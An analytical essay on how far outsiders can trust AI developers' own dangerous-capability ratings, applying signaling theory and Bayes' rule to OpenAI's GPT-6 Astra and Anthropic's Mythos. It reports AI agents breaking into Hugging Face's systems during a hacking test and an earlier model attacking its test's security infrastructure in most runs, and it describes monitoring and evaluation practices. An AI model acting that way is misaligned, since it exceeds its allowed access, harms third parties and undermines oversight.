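# How far to trust AI developers' own ratings of their models' dangerous capabilities

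## What is a developer's own capability rating, and who decides it?

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the level of cybersecurity capability it calls Critical. OpenAI says this means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find previously unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person steering each step. It was the first OpenAI model to receive that rating. OpenAI itself defined Critical, picked the tests and judged the results.

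A capability rating is a developer's published judgement that one of its models has, or has not, reached a defined level of dangerous capability. Ratings concern disasters rather than everyday misuse. OpenAI, for example, defines "severe harm" as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It rates its models on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research.

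Companies began voluntarily publishing the policies behind these ratings in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve had done so, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that tests AI models. Nine of the twelve policies contain capability thresholds, which describe what a model must be able to do to count as reaching a level. The wording differs by company. California law now requires large developers to publish a framework that covers their thresholds, but each developer still writes its own.

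### From a threshold to a score

OpenAI, for example, describes its procedure in some detail in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Staff first work out how a model could lead to severe harm, then write the threshold. In biology, a model reaches the High level if it gives novices (people with basic technical training) meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021.

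The direct test would be to let novices try to make a weapon, and nobody is going to run it. OpenAI tests for something nearby instead. It reasons that a large part of the difficulty for a novice is laboratory skill, above all tacit knowledge (the know-how that people pick up at the bench and seldom write down) and the ability to see why an experiment failed. So, alongside earlier laboratory studies and attempts by experts to draw harmful help out of the model, it gave Astra four sets of questions on those skills. For each set OpenAI uses an indicative threshold, a score that it treats as a sign, though not proof, that the model has reached the capability threshold. It took all four from the performance of human experts. The results stand in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026):

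| Question set | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols, 108 questions | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge, 60 multiple-choice questions | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols, 156 questions | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

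Astra's result on the tacit-knowledge questions depends on how OpenAI scores refusals. Astra's unadjusted score is well below the threshold. But the model refused or only partly answered roughly a quarter of the questions, because OpenAI trains its models to hold back on dangerous biology, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model knew the answer. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a success, Astra's score crossed the threshold.

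Getting around refusals is part of elicitation, which means testers' efforts to bring out the most a model can do, through prompts, tools, extra training or computing time. OpenAI's framework calls for testing with the strongest settings, the best supporting software available and, where necessary, a helpful-only model, a version without the usual refusals, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model. The helpful-only version does not always do better. In one of the tests for the Critical level in biology, the model has to predict how mutations change the way a protein works. The helpful-only Astra scored 0.35 and the ordinary one 0.40. OpenAI reported the higher figure, which was still below the 0.60 mark it had set.

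Even good elicitation yields only a lower bound, as OpenAI acknowledges, since somebody may later find a better prompt or build a better tool.

OpenAI relies on judgement both to set the marks for its tests and to decide what rating the results justify. Astra passed three of the four marks for High in biology, but OpenAI suspects that two of those three tests have become too easy to be informative, and it may retire them. It concluded that it should treat Astra as High in biology as a precaution, and added that further laboratory studies might change that conclusion. The marks for Critical in biology are even less firm. OpenAI admits that they are difficult to set, and it chose provisional figures for three new tests with the help of internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

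### Who makes the decision

OpenAI's staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report and submit it to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for a deeper investigation, which may involve outside evaluators or laboratory work. It also reads a Safeguards Report on the refusals, monitoring, access limits and security measures that OpenAI plans to apply, and judges whether these reduce the risk enough for release.

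The advisory group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes every final decision, appoints the group's members and chair, and may decide without the group. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse those decisions. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, an article published the same day as the framework, pointed out that the framework did not name the advisory group's members. The board committee has more distance from management. According to the same article, OpenAI had announced that Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, would chair the committee and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, no longer sat on it.

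By November 2026 OpenAI had added more checkpoints. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches the public. OpenAI wrote only that it "may" review its determinations with the advisory group.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind, two other leading developers, also make the decision internally. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer approve a release and notify the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects part of the board. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, internal councils approve a release only if they accept a written argument that the company has the model's dangers under control.

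Outsiders can contribute only by invitation. OpenAI commits to working with independent testers if it thinks a model warrants deeper testing and such testing is "available and feasible", and its advisory group may ask outside experts for their opinion. Their reports become part of the evidence, but they have no vote in the decision.

### Reached, not ruled out, not reached

A developer can conclude that a model has reached a given capability level, that it might have, or that it has not. OpenAI's ratings of Astra include all three verdicts. OpenAI found that the model had reached Critical in cybersecurity. It could not rule out High in biology, so it gave a precautionary rating there. In AI self-improvement, it found that Astra had not reached High.

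OpenAI's obligations depend on which level a model has reached. At High, OpenAI must protect the model against theft during development and, before release, have safeguards in place that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. If the model is High in cybersecurity, OpenAI must also have safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before employees use it on a large scale. At Critical, OpenAI must apply safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model, and must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would meet a Critical standard.

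In April 2025 OpenAI had not yet written a standard for sufficient safeguards at the Critical level, and it said it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached that level. On 18 August 2026, when Astra was already suspected of reaching it, OpenAI was still promising a revision in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI rated a further model, GPT-6.1 Terra, as Critical in October, and Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) still took the definition of Critical from the April 2025 version. OpenAI has described Astra's safeguards at length and judged them sufficient, but it seems to have done so before revising the framework that should have defined "sufficient" at this level.

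A precautionary rating means only that the developer cannot rule out that the model has reached the level. OpenAI's advisory group does not have this rating among its formal options, although the company commits to starting work on safeguards once a model looks likely to cross a threshold. In practice, a precautionary rating carries much the same duties as a firm one. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August 2026 that the company could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. OpenAI paused internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security controls, and it monitored all use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing. The firm rating came 25 days later. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic treats any model as above a threshold unless the company can show that the model is far enough below it.

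A company has to do the least when it rates a capability level "not reached". If a model stays under the indicative thresholds, the advisory group may conclude that it lacks the capability and recommend no further action. The company must still meet the requirements of any lower level the model has reached. For example, OpenAI found that Astra had not reached Critical in biology, and kept the safeguards for High in place.

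### What a model can do and what it tends to do

All these ratings measure what a model can do when someone gets the most out of it. They don't measure how it tends to behave when left to its work, which can improve even as its dangerous capabilities grow. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a hacking test. OpenAI then built a test that gave a model very hard hacking tasks and the chance to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving them. GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model OpenAI compares Astra with, attempted such attacks in 56 per cent of runs without its usual safeguards. Astra never did, according to OpenAI. So the model with the higher cyber rating behaved better, at least in this test. OpenAI later added a caution to its account of Astra's alignment tests that the absence of failures in them does not establish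 that the model will behave reliably in other settings.

Developers have a reason to rate a model's capabilities separately from its behaviour. Good behaviour may fail under pressure from a skilled attacker or in an untested situation, and the model's capabilities then determine how much damage it can do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied Astra's release, therefore reports the model's Critical rating and its improved conduct under separate headings. Similarly, METR notes that developers who sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must define their risk tiers in terms of capabilities and may also include tendencies.

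The public learns most of this from the system card, in which a developer reports a model's tests, ratings and safeguards at release. OpenAI published Astra's system card on 3 September 2026 and amended it three times that month. The decision-makers read a different file, and OpenAI reserves the right to summarise or redact what it publishes to protect safety or its intellectual property. Employees, but not outsiders, have the right to ask for a summary of what the advisory group recommended.

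High ratings are recent. The first ones came in this order:

- May 2025: Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, the stricter set of safeguards in its scheme of AI Safety Levels, as a precaution.
- July 2025: OpenAI gives its first High rating in biology, a month after announcing that its models were approaching the level.
- February 2026: OpenAI treats a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time.
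- September 2026: OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity.

In February OpenAI "treated" a model as High, but in September it stated that Astra "meets" the threshold, which is a stronger claim. OpenAI knows the model better than anyone else does, and it also has more at stake in the rating. Outsiders get the rating, a selection of scores and a description of the safeguards. What can they reasonably infer when a developer declares its own model dangerous or not dangerous?

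## Why can a costly statement be believed when a cheap one cannot?

American courts usually refuse to hear hearsay, a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it asserts, because nobody can cross-examine the person who made it. But people rarely admit to debts they don't owe, and the Federal Rules of Evidence allow an exception for such statements against interest. If the speaker is unavailable, the court may admit a statement that put their money, property or freedom at such clear risk that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it.

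A developer that rates its own model as dangerous seems to be in a similar position, since it would presumably rather not say so.

The exception is narrow, though. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), a man whom police had caught with cocaine in his car admitted carrying it and told an investigator that it belonged to Williamson. The Supreme Court held that the exception covers only the remarks that themselves incriminate the speaker. Admitting that he carried the drugs hurt the man, but naming a bigger culprit may well have helped him. In its documents on Astra, OpenAI similarly combines an awkward admission, that the model has reached Critical in cybersecurity, with a claim in its own favour, that its safeguards are sufficient. The admission doesn't make the claim about safeguards more believable.

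The legal rule doesn't specify how much the speaker must stand to lose, or what to think if the speaker also gains something by confessing. Economists have worked on both problems since the 1970s.

### Talk that costs nothing

A statement is cheap talk if it costs the same whether it is true or false and nobody can check it. Whether a listener should believe such talk depends a lot on how far the speaker and listener want the same thing. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, criticize economists for sometimes assuming that it generally leads to good outcomes and sometimes assuming that nobody should ever believe it.

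Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, made this precise. In their model a well-informed sender reports to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. The sender ends up dividing the range of possible facts into bands and reporting only the band in which the truth lies. The closer the two sides' interests are, the more the receiver can learn. (Kono and Kandori (2021) later corrected part of the proof, but the theorem stands.)

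Suppose a model's danger is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100. The public wants an accurate estimate. The developer wants fewer restrictions, so it would like the public's estimate to be 10 points too low. If the public believed exact figures, a developer with a model at 60 would report 50. The public would learn to add 10, the developer would lower its figures further, and soon the figures would be useless.

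The public can still believe a developer that reports only "low" or "high". Suppose "low" means below 70 and "high" means above. The public guesses 35, the middle of the band, when it hears "low", and 85 when it hears "high". A developer whose model is at 69 would like the public to guess 59. That is 24 points from 35 and 26 points from 85, so the developer truthfully reports "low". A developer whose model is at 71 would like a guess of 61, which is closer to 85, so it reports "high". Neither has a reason to lie, even though lying carries no penalty.

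When there is a gap of 10 points between what the two sides want, the developer can credibly use at most two bands, "low" and "high". "Low" then covers 70 points of the scale and "high" only 30, so some fairly dangerous models are rated "low". With a gap of only 2 points, the developer could use five bands. At 25 points, "high" disappears and the developer gives the same answer whatever it knows.

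Outsiders needn't dismiss a statement just because it is easy to make, if the company's interests are close to theirs. But they can't easily tell how close those interests are, and a company can profess good intentions just as easily. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, argues that a developer's declaration of ethical commitment signals ethical intent only if the developers that make such declarations reliably act on them.

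### Talk that outsiders can check

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) starts from the opposite extreme, where a seller may keep quiet but can't lie because buyers can check every claim afterwards at no cost. The seller has a box that could hold up to 100 apples, and buyers know that he has counted them. If the label reads "at least six apples", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven could truthfully have written "at least seven" and charged more. If there is no label, they should conclude that the box is empty. Since buyers assume the lowest number the label allows, the seller does best to state the exact number, even if it is small.

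Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, gets the same result for a salesman who can withhold facts about his product but can't misreport them. The buyer assumes that anything withheld is unfavourable, so the salesman discloses everything.

If outsiders could easily check developers' ratings of their AI models, and assumed the worst of any developer that stayed silent, they would not need to trust a company's candour or ask what it had given up to make its rating. The developer of the safest model would prove its safety to escape suspicion. The developer of the next safest would then have to do the same, and so on, until only the developer of the most dangerous model was silent and outsiders could infer which model that was.

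But the argument works only if outsiders can verify what is disclosed, and they mostly can't verify capability ratings. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which anyone can measure, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can test because it isn't clear what "best" means. A rating falls between the two. An outsider with the same questions and the same version of the model could check a score, though few outsiders have access to the helpful-only model. Whether the score amounts to High is a matter of judgement.

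Outsiders would also have to verify that the developer had left nothing out. Milgrom admits that his buyer can, in effect, check the statement "I have reported everything I know." He then considers a buyer who can take in only some of the facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. A system card also contains only a selection of the facts, but its readers may not know how many tests the developer ran. Milgrom mentions the problem of a buyer who can't verify how many facts there are, but doesn't explore it.

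A developer that tests its model half-heartedly can truthfully report that it found no sign of a dangerous capability. The buyers in Grossman's example can draw conclusions from a vague label because they know the seller has counted the apples. Outsiders who can't tell how hard a developer looked have no such basis for suspecting that it is withholding bad news.

Grossman also concedes that his result fails when disclosure is costly, as it often is for AI developers. Brundage points out in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* that revealing the information needed to show that an AI system is harmless may compromise security, privacy or intellectual property. A company that withholds the details of a hacking test may be hiding a bad result, or it may be keeping a method of attack from criminals. Because the reason may be innocent, the public can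 no longer assume the worst when a company stays silent, and the company no longer faces that pressure to disclose.

Grossman proposes a warranty for cases where buyers can't verify quality. Few buyers can judge how well a car is built, but they can all see whether it breaks down, and a seller who knows the car is sound can afford to promise compensation if it does. A seller who offers less than full cover invites suspicion. An AI developer could likewise promise to pay for any disaster its model helped to cause, but I doubt this would work well for the disasters that ratings concern. In Grossman's basic model the buyer has no influence on whether the product fails, whereas in a case of misuse the attacker's choices matter a great deal. The damage could also exceed everything the company owns, in which case it couldn't pay in full.

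Without checks or warranties, the buyers in Grossman's model treat all sellers as identical, so good sellers need some other way to show that their products are better.

### Statements that would not pay if they were false

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) uses education as an example of a costly statement that can be believed. Employers can't see how productive an applicant will be, but they can see how much education the applicant has. Some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2. Education doesn't make anyone more productive in this example, but an amount *y* of it costs a less productive worker *y* in money and effort, and a more productive worker half as much.

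Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** of education and 1 to everyone else. Getting the education then raises a worker's wage by 1. The less productive workers skip it if it costs them more than 1, so *y\** must be above 1. The more productive workers, whose cost is half of *y\**, get it if that cost is less than 1, so *y\** must be below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers perfectly, even though the education teaches them nothing useful.

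Education works as a signal here because it costs the two groups different amounts. If it cost everyone *y*, the requirement could separate the groups only if it were both above 1 and below 1, which is impossible.

Cost alone doesn't make a statement believable. Suppose that half the workers belong to each group, and that the employer pays the average, 1.5, to anyone with 0.4 units of education, and 1 to anyone without. Everybody gets the education, since it costs at most 0.4 and raises the wage by 0.5, so the employer still can't tell the groups apart. A higher cost doesn't necessarily convey more information either. Requiring 1.9 units sorts the workers no better than requiring 1.1, and it wastes more of their effort.

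Even a difference in cost may not make a signal credible. Spence imagines that education is available only in amounts of one or three units. One unit doesn't separate the more productive workers from the less productive, and three units cost the more productive workers more than they gain, so education can't work as a signal. Developers' frameworks also have only a few fixed levels, and the duties attached to High or Critical may cost too little or too much for a rating to be a credible signal.

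Spence's job market differs from AI in two ways. His employers eventually find out how productive their workers are, and they correct their beliefs if education turns out to mean less than they thought. The public rarely gets a comparable correction, because nobody will run the direct test of a High rating in biology. But Spence's workers apply for jobs too seldom to build a reputation for honesty, while AI developers publish ratings repeatedly. If somebody catches a developer in a false rating, people will be less likely to believe its next one, though this helps only to the extent that false ratings can be detected.

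### The condition for a capability rating

The same reasoning gives a condition for believing a developer's high rating. Imagine two developers, one whose model has a dangerous capability and one whose model doesn't. Each knows the truth about its own model, and outsiders don't. Three quantities matter:

- B is what a developer gains from a high rating, for instance attention or a reputation for technical strength.
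- C is the cost of the safeguards that the rating triggers.
- L is the loss that a developer should expect if it leaves a dangerous model without a high rating: accidents, lawsuits, damage to its name, each weighted by its probability.

The developer without the capability gets B − C if it claims a high rating and 0 if it doesn't, so it refrains if C > B. The developer with the capability also gets B − C from a high rating, assuming that the safeguards prevent the loss, but it can expect to lose L if it keeps quiet. It declares the capability if B − C > −L, which is the same as C < B + L.

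A high rating therefore separates the two developers when

**B < C < B + L.**

Safeguards cost both developers the same, unlike education in Spence's example, but the developers differ in how much they stand to lose by keeping quiet. The range of safeguard costs that makes a high rating informative is exactly L wide. If a developer had nothing to lose by hiding a dangerous model, L would be zero, and no safeguard cost, however large, would make its high rating informative.

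The figures below are illustrative and in arbitrary units. In each case, the developer compares what it gets from a high rating with what it gets from no rating.

| B | C | L | Developer without the capability | Developer with the capability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 10 | −3 if high, 0 if not | −3 if high, −10 if not | Only the capable developer declares |
| 6 | 5 | 10 | +1 if high, 0 if not | +1 if high, −10 if not | Both declare |
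| 2 | 5 | 2 | −3 if high, 0 if not | −3 if high, −2 if not | Neither declares |

When B is 6, a high rating brings a developer more than the 5 it spends on safeguards, so even the developer of a harmless model would give one. Someone who looked only at the cost would still find the rating convincing. I think this is the main weakness in the argument that a high rating must be true because it is costly. Readers also have to know what the developer gets in return.

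That is hard to work out, partly because ratings have several audiences. Rosenstock notes that the same public signal can mean different things to different readers. A regulator may read "Critical in cybersecurity" as a warning, while an investor may read it as evidence that the model is the most powerful on the market. Readers of capability ratings don't agree on whether more capability is good news, whereas Grossman's apple buyers all think more apples are better.

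In the last row, L is only 2, and the developer of the dangerous model does better by staying quiet. This is plausible even for a model that could cause a catastrophe, because L includes only the developer's own losses and most of the harm would fall on other people. In this example, the signal could be repaired by raising the developer's expected loss above 3, or by bringing the cost of safeguards below 4 while keeping it above 2. Cheaper safeguards can thus make developers more honest, provided they don't become so cheap that anyone would claim a high rating.

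Competition can also raise C. Rosenstock observes that expensive signals may be incompatible with commercial success. If a developer pays for safeguards and its rivals don't pay for similar ones, it may lose customers to them, and that loss could push C past the upper limit.

Precautionary ratings exist because developers often don't know whether their model has the capability, though we have assumed so far that they do. Let *p* be the developer's own estimate of the probability that its model has the capability. Its expected loss from staying quiet is then *p* × L, and it gives a high rating if C < B + *p*L. With B = 2, C = 5 and L = 10, this happens when *p* exceeds 30%. A high rating from such a developer would mean "we think there is more than a 30% chance", which is much weaker than "our model can do this". Outsiders could work out the 30% threshold only if they knew B, C and L.

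### Which costs count

In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, distinguishes four types of costly signal. The paper is about how governments and companies reveal their intentions, so it defines costly signals as statements or actions that will harm the sender politically, reputationally or financially if it backs down. A capability rating is a factual claim about a model, but it also contains a promise of this kind, because the developer promises to apply the safeguards that go with the rating.

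CSET calls public commitments of this sort "tying hands". A developer ties its hands by publishing a framework that states which safeguards each rating requires. The commitment is weaker if the developer can rewrite the framework later. OpenAI was promising to rewrite its framework while it was still deciding on Astra's rating.

Sunk costs are costs that the sender accepts from the start. CSET's examples include large investments in testing facilities. Such an investment suggests that a company takes testing seriously, but it is little evidence of whether a particular rating is right, because the company has spent the same money whatever the tests find.

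Installment costs are paid in the future. For a model rated highly dangerous, they would include monitoring users and restricting access for as long as the model stays in service. These costs seem the most useful for judging a rating, since a developer that exaggerated its model's danger would have to keep paying them. But outsiders need to see that the payments continue. If a developer announces strict monitoring and quietly relaxes it a month later, the cost C was lower than it appeared.

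Reducible costs are those the sender pays up front but can offset over time. CSET gives the example of investing in AI models that are easier to interpret. The cost of safeguards may also be reducible. If a developer builds a system to vet users, and customers later pay extra for vetted access, the developer recovers part of C, and the remainder may be less than B.

Outsiders can misjudge all of these. CSET warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments, and that officials may misread signals without the context. For example, a regulator may see a delay as a heavy sacrifice when it suited the company, which was short of computing power anyway.

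The costs also have to be large enough to matter. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) extends Sobel and Crawford's model by giving the sender two messages, one free and one in which misreporting is costly. As that cost shrinks, the model approaches pure cheap talk. A high rating that triggered only token safeguards would also be close to cheap talk.

### From a rating to a degree of belief

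Real ratings won't sort developers as perfectly as the inequality does, because B, C and L differ from one company to the next, outsiders can only guess at them, and tests go wrong. A high rating should make an outsider more confident, but not certain, that a model has the capability. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the size of the change. The percentages that follow are again illustrations, not estimates of how any developer behaves.

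Suppose that 20 of 100 models have some dangerous capability, and that developers give a high rating to 80% of the capable models and 10% of the others. Then 16 capable models and 8 others get a high rating. Before seeing any rating, an outsider should put the chance that a given model has the capability at 20%. A high rating should raise that estimate to 67% (16 of 24), and a low rating should lower it to 5% (4 of 76).

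Now suppose that high ratings become more expensive, and developers avoid them when they can. They give one to only 40% of the capable models and 2% of the others. That makes 8 high ratings for capable models and, on average, 1.6 for the rest, so a model with a high rating now has an 83% chance of having the capability. But the 90.4 models with a low rating include 12 capable ones. A model with a low rating therefore has a 13% chance of having the capability, not much below the 20% that the outsider started with.

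A high rating is bad for the developer that gives it. This discourages developers of harmless models from exaggerating, which makes high ratings more credible. But it also discourages developers of dangerous models from admitting the danger, so low ratings are less reassuring.

Precaution has the opposite effect. Suppose developers give a high rating whenever they can't rule the capability out, and as a result 95% of the models that have it and 30% of those that don't are rated high. A model rated high then has only a 44% chance of having the capability, because 24 of the 43 models rated high don't have it. A model rated low has a less than 2% chance.

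| How developers behave | High ratings: capable models / others | Chance of the capability after a high rating | After a low rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly accurate | 80% / 10% | 67% | 5% |
| Deterred by cost | 40% / 2% | 83% | 13% |
| Precautionary | 95% / 30% | 44% | 2% |

An outsider who wants to be sure that a low-rated model is harmless should prefer ratings from precautionary developers, even though most of their high ratings are false alarms.

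A high rating from the same sort of company also deserves less belief when the capability is rarer. If only 5 of the 100 models had the capability, the fairly accurate developers would give high ratings to 4 of them and to 9.5 of the other 95, so a model with a high rating would have about a 30% chance of having the capability.

*Signaling to Experts* (Kurlat and Scheuer, 2019) changes Spence's model so that some employers can judge applicants directly, though imperfectly. Some of the best workers then skip the education, and the better-informed employers hire them anyway. A developer might similarly see less need to publish a high rating if the customers or officials it cared about had already tested the model. The rest of the public would then see no high rating and might draw the wrong conclusion.

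To apply this arithmetic to a real company, outsiders would need to know how often it gives low ratings to models that have the capability. They can't get that figure from the company's ratings alone, because a mistaken low rating looks just like a correct one, so someone other than the company has to test the models.

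## What does a high rating cost the developer, and what does it gain?

When OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, it was already doing an expensive clean-up. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face the month before, and it had stopped a good deal of work to repair its security. The rating then led it to stop more. Only the cost of this additional stoppage is a reason to believe the rating, because OpenAI would have needed the clean-up whatever rating it gave Astra.

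### What OpenAI paid for Astra

Right after the break-in, OpenAI stopped running its leading models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reach the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way of running code, then reviewed the remaining work item by item to decide what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. In August OpenAI gave both the break-in and Astra's possible rating as reasons for slowing down, but on 1 September it described the two-week pause as a response to the break-in, meant to harden its training systems. The rating was therefore at most part of the reason for the pause, and may not have been a reason at all.

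It is easier to tell what caused the disruption that began on 7 August. OpenAI paused the internal Astra work that did not meet its new security requirements, and eleven days later a significant number of those jobs were still waiting to move to safer systems. OpenAI also encrypted Astra's saved versions. According to the system card, new versions had to pass alignment tests and then go through a period of restricted use before most employees could use them as coding agents.

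Monitoring falls under both headings. After the break-in, OpenAI required it for all reinforcement learning and testing with tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After 7 August, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers, though this varies a lot between jobs.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the precautionary rating. It says it delayed parts of the model's development and release, but it hasn't given its original target date, and ordinary preparation would have taken some of those 27 days.

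At release, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, with wider access for defenders to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI warned everyone else that its checks might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running jobs and jobs with no obvious connection to security. If OpenAI's monitor halts a task in ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but if a business is running the task through OpenAI's programming interface, the task ends. OpenAI applies this monitoring to all customers' use of Astra with tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost".

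| Cost | Dates in 2026 | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Halt to research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | From July | Break-in |
| Pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, over by 18 August | Break-in |
| Hold on the largest planned training run, for future versions of Astra | Until 28 August | Both |
| Halt to Astra work below the new security standard | From 7 August | Rating |
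| Monitoring of all internal Astra use with tools | From 7 August | Rating |
| Limits on advanced cyber features | From 3 September | Rating |
| Monitoring and interruption of customers' work | From 3 September | Both |

OpenAI wrote in August that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no dollar figure.

The break-in also affected how much the rating was worth as evidence. Much of the new security was already under way, so a high rating, whether true or false, added less to OpenAI's costs than it would have without the break-in. But hiding a dangerous model had become riskier, because OpenAI could hardly have claimed to be surprised if Astra had gone on to attack somebody. Members of Congress had also introduced an "AI Kill Switch" bill in July, and in August the European Union gained powers to inspect models, restrict their sale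 and fine their developers, according to a press report republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

### What Anthropic paid for Opus 4 and Mythos

Anthropic could still sell Claude Opus 4 to nearly everyone after it applied its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. It tightened security against theft of the model and filtered users' requests and the model's replies to catch help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which few customers ask about. Earlier that year, Anthropic's researchers had reported that a prototype of the filters raised refusals of ordinary requests by less than half a percentage point and added about 24% to the computing needed to run the model. If the deployed filters performed similarly, Anthropic's main expenses from ASL-3 were computing power and security staff, and it lost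 hardly any customers.

In April 2026 Anthropic declined to sell Claude Mythos Preview to the public because of its hacking ability, and instead offered it to a coalition that included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and Broadcom. Members were to use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in important open-source software. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reported that Anthropic gave them $100 million in usage credits and donated another $4 million to open-source security.

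That is less generous than it sounds. The credits and the donation together came to less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, which was $11.56 billion according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The credits also presumably cost Anthropic less than their face value, since it pays only for the computing that customers use, and they introduce its product to some very large companies that may later pay for it.

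The delay probably cost more. The public could not buy a model of Mythos's class until 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with cybersecurity and biology requests blocked, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class model for the public*. If selling Mythos to everybody would have raised Anthropic's revenue by 5%, the two-month wait would have cost it nearly $400 million at that quarter's rate of sales. The 5% is an illustration, and the loss would be smaller if Anthropic had lacked the computing power to serve more customers.

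Anthropic's worst setback came in June 2026, when the government barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic took both models offline for every customer. Anthropic believed that officials had heard of a way around Fable's safeguards. SAN's *Anthropic suspends latest AI models after historic Trump administration order* reported the company's response that the security flaws involved were minor and that other public models could find them too. No capability rating obliged Anthropic to shut down its models, but the company had said in April that its model was too dangerous to sell, so it should not have been very surprised if the government agreed.

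Anthropic has since reduced some of the disruption its safeguards cause customers. It acknowledged that many users found Fable's safeguards too broad, and in September it released new versions that it said would interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often. Some users could also expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interruptions per session, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Part of the drop might come from more accurate filters, which would help customers without making anyone less safe. Still, anyone who judged Anthropic's sincerity in June by how much its safeguards irritated customers would have had to revise that judgement within three months.

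### What a developer gets in return

The most obvious gain is attention. Platformer called the Mythos announcement a "striking and mostly unsettling moment" in AI development, a description few product launches receive. A high rating also helps with investors who take it as a sign of a technical lead, since a model that can break into well-defended systems is probably good at programming in general.

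A developer can sell restricted access to a model as a product. A bank or a software company has good reason to want a model that can find weaknesses in its systems before criminals do, and it may want the model more if criminals can't get it. OpenAI's Daybreak programme and Anthropic's coalition both put the developer in close contact with such customers.

High ratings may also help a developer get regulation it wants. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that Anthropic tells investors its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors that don't adopt similar ones. Rules that bound every developer would remove that disadvantage, and alarming ratings make such rules easier to argue for. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive,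 has called for a coordinated slowdown, and that Altman and Elon Musk have echoed him. Such calls can be sincere even when the people making them stand to profit from a slowdown.

Finally, a high rating gives the developer some protection from blame. If a criminal uses Astra in an attack, OpenAI can reply that it warned everybody and applied safeguards. This protection is limited, though, because the same warning shows that OpenAI knew what the model could do when it decided to sell it.

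### Is it just marketing?

In April 2026 Sam Altman, whose company OpenAI competes with Anthropic, told the podcaster Ashlee Vance that Anthropic's handling of its Mythos model was "clearly incredible marketing". Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) reported that he compared it to telling people you have built a bomb and are about to drop it on them, then offering to sell them a bomb shelter for $100 million. He also suggested that some people in the industry use safety as an excuse to keep AI in the hands of a few, and said that OpenAI would lean towards broader releases.

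Altman was not a neutral judge, and the $100 million in Anthropic's announcement was credit for its partners. Just over four months later, his own company limited Astra's advanced cyber features to a small group of testers. That doesn't show that he was wrong about Anthropic, since OpenAI may have acted because the model worried it or because it had seen how well Anthropic's marketing worked.

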